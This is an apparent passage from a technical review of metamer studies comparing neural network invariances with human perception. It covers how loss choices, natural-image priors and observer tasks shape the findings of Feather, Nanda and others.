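Later data mostly resolve the NeurIPS reviewer's concern about imperfect matches, which was reasonable in 2019. Feather and colleagues measured match quality at 219 stages across their visual networks. At the network's final stage, the metamers' average Spearman correlation with the target exceeded 0.99 in 209 of the 219 cases. The matches at the stage where the metamers were generated were also good, though descent did somewhat better at some stages than at others. Those differences explained little or none of the variation in how well people recognised the images. Other ways of running the descent changed the look of the metamers somewhat, but people were just as unable to recognise them.

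Any recognition rate depends on the seed as well as the network. Feather and colleagues show metamers of the same ResNet50 from four noise seeds, and the late-stage images resemble noise for all four. But the seeds are all the same kind of noise, and other kinds of seed would give very different scores. If the seed is the target itself, the error is zero from the start, descent never changes the image, and people recognise it every time. If the seed is a photograph of a truck and the target is a bear, the image from a standard network will probably still look like the truck, given what Engstrom and colleagues found, and people will score below chance.

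Even with a neutral seed, the recognition rate doesn't estimate how many of a network's metamers people would recognise. That would require sampling evenly from the whole set of metamers, which Feather and colleagues acknowledge their procedure is not guaranteed to do. The procedure uses gradient descent, which stops at the first matching image it reaches.

Uneven sampling can't explain away the failure of the ten standard networks, since a single unrecognisable metamer is enough to reveal an invariance that people lack. But it could distort a comparison between two networks. If people would recognise half of all the metamers of both network A and network B, but descent from grey noise ended in the recognisable half more often for A, then A would score better without having better invariances. Feather's group knew of no reason to expect such a bias, but could not see how to rule it out fully.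 I therefore have more confidence in the finding that late layers have invariances that people lack than in any ranking of networks by the size of the gap.

### Networks trained without labels

Training on category labels might cause the mismatch with human perception. A network trained only to output "dog" need not preserve anything else about the picture, while animals and infants learn to see mostly without labels. To test this, Feather and colleagues generated metamers from four self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures, and compared each network with one of the same design trained on labels. SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL use the ResNet50 design, and IPCL uses a modified AlexNet. Training rewards all four for giving similar representations to two altered versions of one photograph, such as different crops. All but BYOL are also trained to give different photographs dissimilar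 representations.

People's recognition again fell at successive stages of the network, approaching chance at the final stages. Some of the self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition there was still low, and the images looked little like their targets. Training on labels therefore can't be the main cause of the mismatch with human perception.

The result is striking because these networks are trained directly to ignore changes that people also ignore. But the training only compares photographs with altered photographs. It does not penalise a network for giving a photograph and a patch of static the same representation, so the network can learn many other invariances along with the intended ones.

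Feather's group also suggest that brains may achieve invariance without discarding differences. A brain could represent an object's identity and its pose along separate directions, so that a later step could read the identity and ignore the pose, with both still available. Recognition would then be invariant to pose even though the representation was not. However, a network that keeps every detail until its last step, like the invertible classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues, would pass the metamer test at its earlier layers almost automatically, because an image that exactly matched the original's activations there would also match it in every pixel.

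### Texture bias and an older model of vision

Standard networks also tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. A network that responds to a cat's fur but not its outline could match the cat to a jumble of fur that people might not recognise. Researchers can reduce this bias by training on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with each photograph repainted in the style of another picture, so that texture no longer identifies the object.

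Feather and colleagues tested a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained this way with 21 participants. People found these networks' metamers about as hard to recognise as those of the standard versions, and recognition declined across stages in the same way (P = 0.979 for ResNet50 and 0.487 for AlexNet). An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit, but the results make texture bias an unlikely explanation for a fall from nearly perfect recognition to guessing.

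The mismatch also occurs outside deep learning, in HMAX, a much shallower model whose filtering and pooling steps imitate cells in the primate visual cortex. When Feather and colleagues generated metamers by matching its last stage, 20 participants found them about as unrecognisable as those from the deep networks.

### Speech networks

The same happens with sound. Feather and colleagues tested two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip of speech. Both first convert the sound into a cochleagram, a picture of its energy at each frequency over time that approximates the output of the inner ear. Twenty participants listened to the metamers and typed the word they heard, choosing from 793 possibilities, so chance was about 0.13%. They recognised metamers from early stages, but recognition dropped sharply for metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise. A simpler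 model of hearing, which averages the output of its filters over time, also produced unrecognisable speech, although there is good evidence that human hearing uses such averages for other purposes. A failed metamer test thus shows that a representation is insufficient for the task people were doing, but the brain may still contain that representation alongside others.

### Newer networks

Later work has extended the method to more networks without repeating the human experiment. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, generated metamers from VGG19 and ViT-B, a vision transformer, at 20%, 50% and 80% of the network's depth. They found that metamers from late layers of a single network remained unrecognisable, based on the labels that networks gave the images, computed measures of image quality and example pictures.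 This supports the earlier result only to the extent that such measures agree with people. *MAME* (2025) involves human observers, but it uses their feedback to guide the search for metamers, which is a different experiment.

The human evidence therefore comes mainly from tests of older networks. Even the study's only networks from a vision-language model, the two CLIP networks, date from 2021. There seems to be no published recognition test of metamers from the vision-language models now in wide use. The two CLIP networks and the two transformers failed in much the same way as the rest, which is some reason to expect that newer networks would too, but training has changed a good deal since then.

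## How the choice of loss changes the verdict

The pictures that seemed to show recognisable content in late layers came from searches with a natural-image prior, and the metamers that people failed to recognise came from searches without one. But those studies also used different networks and judged the results in different ways, so the contrast alone doesn't prove that the prior made the difference. A better test keeps the network and the scoring fixed and changes only the *loss*, the formula that the search minimises. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Representational Alignment with Human Perception Using Identically Represented Inputs*, ran a test of this kind. Nanda and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in 2023 as *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*

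They attribute the disagreement between earlier studies mainly to the loss. Changing the loss changed the scores, sometimes a great deal, but no loss they tried gave a standard network a good score.

### Three losses for the same network

All three losses share a first term, the distance between the image's representation and the target's. The prior-free loss has only this term. The second loss, which Nanda and colleagues call *human-leaning*, adds a natural-image prior. They count total variation as such a prior, along with the blurring and small random movements used in feature visualisation.

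The third loss is new in their study and they call it *adversarial*. It looks for an image that matches the target inside the network but looks as different from the target as possible:

R(x) = −LPIPS(x, t)

LPIPS is a perceptual distance between two images, computed from the features of a trained network. It has a minus sign in the loss, so lowering the loss by descent increases the distance.

The two-pixel network, which outputs the sum of its pixels, shows how much the three results can differ. The target is (3, 5) and the seed is (6, 0). Without a prior, descent stops at (7, 1), and with the smoothness prior it stops at (4, 4). With a small adversarial term, and pixel values prevented from falling below zero, descent slides along the line of perfect matches to (8, 0). All three images have a sum of 8, but they lie 5.7, 1.4 and 7.1 units from the target. A viewer would probably accept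 the second image and reject the other two, although the network is the same in all three cases.

### Scores under each loss

For each network, Nanda's group picked 100 photographs and a seed of random pixel values. Starting from the seed, they generated an image under each loss to match each photograph's representation in the penultimate layer. They then used LPIPS to check whether each image was closer to its target photograph or to the seed. The score is the percentage closer to the target, so 0 means that every image was closer to the seed, and choosing at random would give about 50.

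The group averaged the scores over several versions of LPIPS, which differ in their trained network or tuning. The ± figures below are standard deviations. CIFAR10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Data | Network | Training | No prior | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | Standard | 0 ± 0 | 16.25 ± 26.42 | 0 ± 0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | Robust | 51.00 ± 34.89 | 45.75 ± 37.39 | 14.00 ± 3.74 |
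| ImageNet | VGG16 | Standard | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | Robust | 55.50 ± 34.14 | 55.50 ± 38.29 | 11.00 ± 3.74 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | Standard | 0 ± 0 | 21.09 ± 13.51 | 1.33 ± 1.89 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | Robust | 63.25 ± 26.23 | 79.00 ± 21.94 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | Standard | 0 ± 0 | 21.88 ± 14.82 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | Robust | 0.25 ± 0.43 | 41.41 ± 16.74 | 1.00 ± 1.41 |

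All seven standard networks in the study scored 0 without a prior. The human-leaning loss raised six of them to between 16 and 27, while the standard ImageNet VGG16 stayed at 0. The best, a DenseNet121 trained on CIFAR10, still had almost three quarters of its images closer to the static than to the target.

The adversarial loss lowered the scores of all the networks, including the robust ones, to 14 or less. The robust ResNet50 scored highest, at 14.00, but its score fell to 3.50 when the group started from much fainter noise.

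The prior changes the verdict most clearly for the robust CIFAR10 VGG16, which scored 0.25 without it, which looks like complete failure, and 41.41 with it. The robust CIFAR10 InceptionV3 gained about as much, rising from 23.25 to 64.75. The prior made less difference for the other robust networks, and the robust ResNet50 scored slightly lower with it.

Four robust CIFAR10 networks rank in the same order with and without the prior: DenseNet121, ResNet18, InceptionV3 and VGG16. The prior mainly narrows the gaps between them. In Nanda and colleagues' own example, it shrinks ResNet18's lead over InceptionV3 from 40 points to about 14. Their claim that the ranking can look very different under different losses is therefore too strong for the first two losses.

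### How far the averages can be trusted

The standard deviations are large because the four versions of LPIPS give very different scores. For the standard ResNet50, the individual scores can be worked out from the published average of 16.25 and standard deviation of 26.42. Each score is a whole number out of 100, and the four add up to 65. The only four such numbers with that standard deviation are 62, 2, 1 and 0. The average is therefore far from every score, since one version of LPIPS put well over half of the images closer to the target and the other three put almost none there.

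The standard ImageNet ResNet18 has an average of 17.00 and a standard deviation of 28.30, so by the same reasoning its scores are 66, 2, 0 and 0. On ImageNet, then, nearly all of the prior's apparent benefit to standard networks comes from a single version of the measure. The evidence from CIFAR10 is better because more than one version showed the standard ResNet18's gain. If only one had, the standard deviation would have been about 37, but it was 13.51.

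LPIPS can also score a network much lower than people do. People judged the robust ResNet50's prior-free images closer to the target 99.5% of the time, while the figure under LPIPS was about 50%.

Scores also vary between parts of the study. The robust CIFAR10 ResNet18 has prior-free LPIPS scores of 63.25, 76.50 and 87.25 in three different places. Different photographs or newly trained copies of the network could explain this. The network's rise from 63.25 to 79.00 under the human-leaning loss is no larger than this variation with the loss held constant. The standard networks' prior-free scores are more stable and never exceed about 1, so their rise on CIFAR10 is probably real.

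The adversarial scores have a different weakness. The search increases the image's LPIPS distance from the target, and LPIPS is then used to measure whether the image is close to the target, so a low score is partly a result of the method. The researchers may have left out the version of LPIPS they used in the search, because the adversarial averages include values such as 0.33, which can be the average of three whole numbers but not of four. Leaving it out would help, but the remaining versions work in much the same way. The example pictures are better support for the low scores, because even the robust ResNet50's adversarial images look nothing like their targets to the researchers.

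### The prior behind the human-leaning scores

The study's main text describes the human-leaning loss as a combination of total variation, blurring, Fourier steps and robustness to small transformations. According to the appendix, the reported results come from robustness to transformations, because it produced the best-looking images. The researchers therefore chose the prior partly for how the results looked, as in the 2014 inversion study.

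This method changes the first term of the loss and adds no penalty. Before each step it applies a random change T to the image, made up of colour jitter, scaling and rotation, and then minimises

‖g(t) − g(T(x))‖ / ‖g(t)‖

The image therefore has to match the target's representation after many alterations. In general, no image can do this perfectly. In the two-pixel network, for example, brightening an image by a tenth raises its sum by a tenth, so an image that matched before no longer matches. Descent finds an approximate match across the alterations, and tends to find images whose representation changes little under T.

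Unlike the human-leaning loss, total variation, the prior behind the best-known positive pictures, smooths the image in the same way whatever the network does. The scores for the human-leaning loss therefore do not test this prior, which might have given higher or lower scores.

Another reason for caution is that these scores measure whether an image looks closer to the target or to a seed of pure static. Any prior that suppresses static moves the image away from the seed, so an image could count as closer to the target just because it is smoother, even if it shows nothing recognisable. The published example for the standard ResNet50 is consistent with this, since Nanda and colleagues say only that the human-leaning image contains some information about the target, such as its colour patterns.

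### Targets that are themselves noise

A natural-image prior can also make a network look less aligned with human perception. Nanda's group replaced the target photographs with random noise and generated matches under each loss. For the ImageNet ResNet50 that they show, the images generated without a prior resembled the noise, but the adversarial images did not. The human-leaning loss failed to reproduce the noise at all.

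The group explains that such priors remove fine detail, which noise largely consists of. Small random movements have the same effect, because a pattern of static no longer lines up with itself after a slight rotation or change of scale. The failure comes from the loss, since the search without a prior found a match in the same network that looked like the target. The human-leaning loss therefore overestimates agreement with people when the target is the kind of picture that the prior favours, but not for every target.

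Noise targets are also a useful check on robust networks. If these networks' metamers resembled their targets only when the targets were photographs, the networks might just be pushing every search towards a photograph-like image. The group therefore asked people whether prior-free images matched to noise looked more like the target or the seed, both of which were now patches of static.

| Robust network | Photographs | Noise like the seed | Noise with a different mean and spread |
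|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet50 | 99.5% | 70.7% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet ResNet18 | 93.2% | 28.7% | 65.1% |
| ImageNet VGG16 | 95.5% | 29.8% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR10 DenseNet121 | 98.7% | 60.7% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR10 VGG16 | 38.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The robust ResNet50 does well even here, so its agreement with people extends at least partly beyond photographs. The other networks' scores fall a long way. The group suggests that some of that drop may reflect the difficulty of the task. In the middle column, the target and the seed come from the same random distribution, so they differ only in the arrangement of the grain. In the last column, they also differ in overall brightness and contrast, and all three ImageNet networks score higher.

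The group reports that the ranking of networks stays the same as for photographs. This is true except on ImageNet with the second kind of noise, where ResNet18 overtakes VGG16. The two were only about two points apart on photographs.

### Total variation tested on people

Feather and colleagues tested the 2014 prior in their 2023 study. Metamers from robust networks had looked less like noise than those from standard networks, and they wondered whether favoring smooth images when generating metamers would produce the same improvement without changing the network. They generated metamers of a standard AlexNet with the same two penalties, total variation (with β = 2) and a 6-norm limit on pixel values. Twenty people then did the usual task of choosing one of 16 categories.

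The group gave the prior a good chance to work. As in the 2014 study, they used a stronger smoothness penalty at later stages. They chose the weight of the second penalty by judging from a few examples which value made the images easiest to recognise. The images came out greyer than expected with the usual step size, so they also ran the experiment with initial steps 16 times as large.

People recognised more of the metamers made with the prior than of those made without it, at both step sizes (F above 131, P < 0.0001). However, they recognised even more of the metamers that the group generated from an adversarially trained AlexNet without any prior (F above 80, P < 0.0001). The metamers made with the prior were still far less recognisable than natural images. These tests pool all the stages of the network, so a large F does not mean that the prior helped equally at every depth.

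The images made with a prior also tended to match their targets less well. At the strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first stage passed the test for an acceptable match, which is why the group needed different weights for different stages. Even among the images that passed, the prior usually made the match worse, so better matching can't explain the improvement in recognition. The prior made the pictures smoother but reduced their agreement with the network, and people found the smoother pictures easier to name.

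This experiment bears more directly on the conflict than the LPIPS scores do, because it uses the original prior, a network with almost the same design as the one in the 2014 inversion study, and human answers. Its main limitation is that it covers only one standard network, and an old one. Deeper networks could respond differently to total variation, but the standard ImageNet VGG16 scored 0 under another prior, which is some reason to doubt that they would do better.

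### How much of the conflict the loss explains

Adding a prior to a standard network did not turn a clear failure into a near pass in either study, which suggests that the loss is not the main reason for the conflict. For the standard ImageNet ResNet50, the human-leaning loss raised the average score by about 16 points, and most of that came from one version of LPIPS. Adversarial training without a prior raised it by 51 points. Adversarial training also helped more than the prior did in the AlexNet experiment.

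The choice of loss has its largest effects on robust networks, where the adversarial term turns moderate scores into very low ones. This can't explain why the earlier studies disagreed, because their disagreement was about the later layers of standard networks and none of them used the adversarial loss.

The loss explains why the published pictures look so different. Mahendran and Vedaldi got unnatural images when they used a much weaker prior, and took this as confirmation that networks have "strong non-natural confounders", meaning that a network can represent unnatural images in nearly the same way as natural ones. Feather and colleagues reached a similar conclusion years later from human experiments.

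A similar conflict arose earlier over SIFT, an older, hand-designed image description. Some researchers had reconstructed recognisable pictures from SIFT codes, while others had shown that adding a little carefully structured noise could make almost any two images nearly identical in SIFT. Mahendran and Vedaldi argued that these findings only seem inconsistent, because such noise is very unlikely to occur in a natural image. The same reasoning applies to deep networks, whose representations can separate natural images well and still match each of them to many images of static.

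The rest of the conflict arises because the studies tested different things. The 2014 study tested what information a code retains, without using outside observers. Several misplaced copies of a flamingo count as retained content by that standard, but they would be evidence against a match with human invariances. *Feature Visualization* is even further from a test of that match, because most of its images have no target to resemble. Nanda's group cite such work as evidence that standard networks have human-like later layers, but its methods can't support a claim that strong.

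The loss therefore explains most of the difference in how the images look but less of the difference in the verdicts. The standard of success probably matters at least as much, although no experiment has varied both on the same networks with human observers.

### The case for comparing networks without a prior

Nanda and colleagues use the prior-free loss for all their later comparisons of training methods. They argue that the adversarial loss gives nearly every network a bad score, which makes it useless for ranking the methods, and that the human-leaning loss introduces a strong bias of its own. Feather and colleagues also leave out the prior because it can hide the mismatch they are testing for. They add that it isn't obvious what prior to use for sound.

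The scores give some support to this choice. The scores of the four robust CIFAR10 networks span about 83 points without a prior and about 45 with one. Most of the narrowing comes from VGG16, the weakest network, which gains 41 points while DenseNet121 gains fewer than 4. A prior can only add what is missing, so it tends to help most where a network has discarded the most. This hides the differences a comparison is meant to find.

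Using a prior also requires choices that can favour one network over another. Feather and colleagues had to adjust its strength from stage to stage within a single AlexNet. Researchers comparing two designs would have to decide whether to use the same strengths for both or tune them separately, and either decision could change the result.

The prior-free loss is a convention that makes comparisons easier, and its score is not necessarily the true level of agreement. Nanda's group treat that score as the correct value when they describe the human-leaning loss as overestimating agreement and the adversarial loss as underestimating it. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that some invariances are not shared, and the adversarial search is the most direct way to find one.

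*Feature Visualization* describes a drawback of that convention. Searches with little or no prior avoid misleading correlations, but their results are less connected to how a network behaves in real use. An engineer who wants to know which photographs a classifier will confuse may learn more from a search that stays close to photographs, as long as every network is tested with the same prior and the prior's effect on the match is reported.

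The prior-free score separates robust networks from one another and from standard ones, but all seven standard networks scored 0. It therefore could not detect whether one of them had slightly more human-like invariances than the rest. Ranking standard networks would require a finer measure, or a seed that the optimization can move away from more easily than static.

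## What human observers are asked to judge

When Nanda and colleagues asked people whether images generated from a robust ResNet50 looked more like the target or the seed, people chose the target 99.5% of the time. Feather and colleagues also generated late-stage metamers from a robust ResNet50, but people could not always say what they showed. These results are compatible because the observers were answering different questions.

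Researchers use four main criteria, listed here roughly from strictest to loosest: people cannot tell the generated image from its target, they put both images in the same category, they match the generated image to the right one of three targets, or they judge it closer to the target than to the seed. Passing a strict test is strong evidence that a network's invariances match human perception, but a network can fail one for reasons that hardly matter. Failing a loose test is strong evidence of a mismatch, while passing one is only weak evidence of a match.

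### Telling the image from its target

The strictest criterion, also used by colour scientists, is that observers cannot tell the images apart. When the question is simply "same or different?", an observer who says "same" whenever in doubt makes the images look better matched than they are. Many studies therefore force a choice, and a network meets the criterion if observers do no better than guessing. In an oddity task, the observer sees three images, two of them alike, and picks out the odd one, so guessing is right a third of the time. In an ABX task, the observer sees image A, image B and then a repeat of one of them, and says which was repeated, so guessing is right half of the time.

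Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, applied this criterion to images matched at the penultimate layer of a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Twelve people kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while images appeared for 100 milliseconds at various distances from it. They did an oddity task and a matching task. In the matching task, they saw one image at the centre and then chose which of two images at the sides was the same.

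People told the standard network's images from the original photographs almost perfectly at every distance from the centre of gaze. With the robust network's images, they did worse as the distance grew, and fell to about chance slightly beyond 30 degrees (roughly three fists' width at arm's length), where vision is poor. Viewed directly, the robust network's images look quite different from the originals.

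That failure does not necessarily count against the network. Feather and colleagues point out that people can tell two images apart using anything their visual system registers, such as the exact shade of a wall or the angle of a leg. Most networks were trained on a single task. A network that names objects could share every invariance that people rely on for that task and still fail the strictest test because it discards the shade of the wall.

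The result also depends on which two images the observer compares. Harrington and Deza sometimes showed two images generated for the same target from different noise seeds. When the images came from the standard network, people could hardly tell them apart because both looked like static. On that comparison alone, the standard network would pass the strictest test, even though its images look nothing like the target.

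*Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using simple models of early vision instead of deep networks. One model averages brightness within windows that widen in proportion to their distance from the centre of gaze. Another also averages the strength of light-dark patterns at several scales and orientations. The researchers looked for the widest windows at which people still could not tell the images apart. For the second model, the ratio of window size to distance was 0.065 when people compared a generated image with the original, and 0.252 when they compared two images generated from noise. The model therefore seems to match human vision with windows nearly four times as wide when the original is left out of the comparison. Starting the two generated images from photographs instead of noise lowered the ratio from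 0.252 to 0.114, though only one observer, who was also an author, did that version.

Asking people to compare images from memory can loosen the criterion further. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026), 45 people looked at a scene, waited five seconds, saw a second image for 200 milliseconds and said whether it was the same. An image can pass this test because the viewer never took in the detail that changed, or forgot it. That suits a study of what people retain from a scene, but a "same" response is weaker evidence that two images look alike than it would be in a side-by-side comparison.

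### Naming the category

Feather's group used a 16-category task (chance level 6.25%) that tests only object naming, which most of their networks learned to do. If a network shares people's invariances for this task, people should give the metamer and the target the same name, even if they can see many differences between them.

Failing the recognition test is more serious than failing to match exactly. Someone who recognises the original but not the metamer can tell the two apart, so the network also fails the strictest test. The late stages of the ten standard networks failed both tests, since people's recognition of their metamers was close to chance.

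Passing this test shows only that people can still recognize a metamer's broad category. The 16 answers cover 231 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so if a metamer of a robin looked like a penguin, "bird" would still count as correct. People can also get the right answer by elimination. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a choice among 16 options inflates the scores, since people can beat chance even with severely distorted images.

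How often people agree with a network depends on the alternative labels they are offered. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to apparently meaningless pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. With two labels to choose from, people agreed with the network on 74% of the 48 pictures, where guessing would give 50%. With 48 labels, they agreed on about 10% of the same pictures, where guessing would give 2%.

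Dujmović and colleagues then offered people four labels for each of ten of these pictures. When the researchers drew the three wrong labels at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When they chose wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network was more than 99% confident that a picture containing a bright orange curve was a volcano, but people had no particular reason to prefer "volcano" when the other labels were lighter, missile and table lamp.

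These pictures were not metamers, but people can use the same process of elimination with metamers. The 16 categories include aeroplanes, bottles, elephants and keyboards, which are easy to tell apart from a rough outline or a patch of colour. The near-chance scores for standard networks are more convincing because even such easy options did not help. But a middling score for a robust network probably overstates how much people could recognise.

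Nanda and colleagues object to using category labels at all. They argue that labels restrict the targets to pictures of recognisable things from a short list of categories, since nobody can be expected to choose among all 1,000 in ImageNet. Requiring labels would have ruled out their surveys with noise targets. They add that collecting labels from people is slow and expensive when there are many networks to compare.

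The first reason is good if the aim is to test invariance beyond ordinary pictures. The second is less convincing as an argument about the question itself, because people have to answer a similarity question too. Most of the saving comes from replacing the observers with LPIPS, and a computed distance can replace people more easily when the question is about similarity.

### Matching to one of three targets

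Nanda's group used two similarity tasks. In one, called clustering, the observer sees three target photographs across the top of a grid and generated images down the side, and assigns each generated image to the photograph it most resembles. An observer guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

Three photographs drawn at random are often easy to tell apart, so a hint of green in the generated image may be enough to pick out a frog. The group therefore built a hard version of the task for ImageNet, using an existing collection of human similarity judgements to present each randomly chosen photograph with the two others that people had found most similar to it. Observers can do well on this version only if the generated image retains something that distinguishes its target from similar photographs.

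A pass shows that the image contains some visible information about its own target. It doesn't show that the image looks good, or even that it looks more like a photograph than like static, because the seed is not one of the options. A score near 33% shows that people could find no useful trace of the target.

### Closer to the target than to the seed

The other task is a *two-alternative forced choice*. The observer sees the generated image x and decides whether it is closer to the target t or to the seed s. If d stands for the distance between two images as a person perceives it, x passes when

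d(x, t) < d(x, s)

and the network's score is the percentage of images that pass, as with the LPIPS scores. Guessing would give 50%, so a score near 0 is a consistent verdict that the images look like the seed and not a sign of confusion.

The group ran both tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with images generated without a prior. Three workers completed each survey of 100 images. The surveys included checks in which the image in question was identical to one of the options, and every worker passed them. The scores below are percentages. The group did not run the hard version for standard networks or for CIFAR10.

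| Data | Network | Training | Target or seed | Matching | Hard matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | Robust | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | Robust | 93.2 | 96.0 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | Robust | 95.5 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | Standard | 5.3 | 38.4 | – |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | Standard | 0.0 | 33.3 | – |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | Standard | 0.0 | 34.0 | – |
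| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | Robust | 38.8 | 55.4 | – |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121 | Standard | 9.8 | 42.4 | – |

The gap between robust and standard ImageNet networks is so wide that three workers are enough to establish it. The standard ResNet50's score of 5.3%, however, depends mostly on which workers took the survey. The published standard deviation is 7.54, and three scores with that average can vary that much only if one worker scored 16% and the other two scored 0%.

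Three workers are too few to rank networks that score about the same. ResNet18 is ahead of VGG16 in the ordinary version of the matching task and behind it in the hard one, although Nanda and colleagues report that the order of the networks is the same in both. Both gaps are small compared with the differences between workers, so neither order means much.

The CIFAR10 rows show that matching is not always the harder task. People thought that most of the robust VGG16's images looked more like the seed than the target, yet they matched 55.4% of them to the right photograph, well above the one-third expected by chance. The pattern is weaker for the standard DenseNet121. Images that were mostly static would produce both results if they held a trace of the target that was clear enough to help people choose between three photographs but too faint to outweigh the resemblance to the seed.

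### How 99.5% can go with poor recognition

The forced choice compares only two distances, so an image can pass while looking very little like its target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that perceived distance runs from 0 for identical images to 10 for images with nothing in common, and that people cannot see a difference smaller than 1 and can recognise the object when the distance to the target is below 4.

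| Image | Distance to target | Distance to seed | Distance to nearest other target | Criteria it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9.8 | 8 | All four |
| B | 3 | 9 | 8 | All but indistinguishability |
| C | 7 | 9 | 8 | Matching and forced choice |
| D | 8 | 4 | 9 | Matching only |
| E | 9.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | None |

Nobody could name the object in image C, but unlike static, it shares a few colours and contours with the photograph. A network whose images were all like C would score 100% on the forced choice but close to 6.25% on the category task. A network whose images were all like A would also score 100% on the forced choice, so that task does not distinguish between the two networks.

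C's success also depends on the seed. If the seed were a blurry patch of similar colours, only 6 units from C, people would choose the seed and C would fail, even though neither C nor its target had changed. Similarly, a more similar photograph among the three options could make C fail the matching task.

People recognise two very different photographs of dogs as dogs, so real recognition involves more than a simple cut-off on distance. But the example shows why a score of 99.5% doesn't contradict Feather and colleagues. The robust ResNet50's 97.1% on the hard matching task is better evidence than its 99.5% on the forced choice, because the faintest likenesses aren't enough to succeed at the harder task. Even there, though, people have the right photograph in front of them, and picking it out is easier than naming the object without it.

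### Why a network that copies its input passes

All four criteria share a weakness, which is that a network can pass them by outputting its input unchanged. If the two-pixel network output both pixel values instead of their sum, the only image that matched the target (3, 5) would be (3, 5) itself. Descent from any seed would end there, and the observer would compare the target with an exact copy. The same would happen for every target, so the network would always pass even the strictest test.

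Feather and colleagues use this argument to explain why passing their test reveals little on its own, while failing it rules a network out as a description of human perception. Nanda and colleagues likewise call their test necessary but not sufficient. To share people's invariances, a network must treat images as the same only when people do, but it can meet that condition without sharing those invariances, by treating hardly any images as the same.

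Broderick and colleagues note that any model that averages over windows will pass if the windows are small enough, because the generated image then approaches the original pixel by pixel. Their brightness model passes with an output that has only about a fifth as many numbers as the image has pixels. It discards a good deal that people don't notice, which is a real similarity to human vision. But it only averages brightness, so it can't treat two views of the same cat as alike.

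The high scores of early layers are weak evidence that their invariances match human perception. The metamers of these layers are near-copies of their targets, so the scores would be about the same if the layers did nothing to the image.

A metamer that people can easily tell from its target but still recognise is more informative than a near-copy. Feather and colleagues suggest combining the recognition task with the strictest test to separate the two. Image B would then count for more than image A, even though it is further from the target. The assessment also has to include the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, because a network that only copies its input cannot classify anything.

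### Letting observers steer the search

All of these tests start from images that a network treats as the same and measure whether people see a difference. *MAME*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in August 2026, instead starts from changes that a network responds to and measures how large they must be before people notice. A copying network would do badly on such a test because it responds to every change to every pixel, including many that people cannot see.

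The search needs directions in which to change an image, and the researchers took these from a robust ResNet50. They recorded activations at an early, a middle and a late layer for 1,000 photographs and summarised each layer with a Gram matrix:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the activation of filter i at position k. Each entry in the matrix measures how strongly two filters respond at the same places, summed over the whole image. The matrix therefore describes texture but not where things are. The researchers then used a statistical method called independent component analysis to reduce the matrices to 100 separate patterns of variation per layer. They kept the three that accounted for most of the variation and scaled each to have a standard deviation of 1 across the photographs.

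Eight people did an ABX task with an original photograph and a version altered along one of these patterns. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, at 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the centre of gaze. After two correct answers in a row, the computer generated a version closer to the original, and after any mistake it generated one further away. This procedure settles where people have a 50% chance of getting two answers in a row right, which means they get each one right about 70.7% of the time. The researchers took that level as the boundary of what people cannot distinguish. There were 54 conditions, combining three layers, three patterns, two directions of change and the three distances, and each person did 25 trials per condition.

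At 4 degrees, the average boundary was 50.7 standard deviations for the early layer, 0.51 for the middle layer and 0.17 for the late one, so people were far less sensitive to changes in the early layer's patterns. These units are not fully comparable, because the chosen patterns account for different shares of the variation at each layer. The researchers therefore used contrast and three computed measures of similarity to compare the just-noticeable images with the originals. The early layer's images differed most on all four measures.

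The researchers conclude that the network's early layer is less well aligned with human vision than its later layers. They reason that any step along one of these patterns changes the network's representation at once, so a network and a person agree best when the person also notices quickly. This differs from the usual finding that early layers do well and late layers badly because the two results concern different mismatches. An early layer can register texture changes that people miss, even while keeping nearly everything they see. A late layer can respond to changes that people notice easily and still give the same representation to a photograph and a patch of static. The search in *MAME* would not uncover this second problem because it follows changes that the network registers.

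The study is best read as a demonstration of a method. It covers three patterns per layer in one network, and the researchers say that more photographs might reveal other informative directions. They also suggest that sensitivity to early-layer changes may vary from image to image, so patterns estimated across many photographs would describe it poorly. Participants saw the images only in peripheral vision, where texture matters more. Gram matrices ignore position, so the results do not apply to the full representations that the other studies match. Many different images share any given value of a pattern, so the measured boundary depends partly on which of them gradient descent happened to find.

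## Whether computed measures can replace human observers

Nanda and colleagues paid each worker $7.50 for a survey of 100 images, so three workers cost $22.50 per network and task. That is affordable for a dozen networks, but they also wanted to compare many training methods and follow some networks through training. They therefore took most of their scores from LPIPS, a computed distance between images, and used the surveys to check it.

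### How LPIPS measures distance

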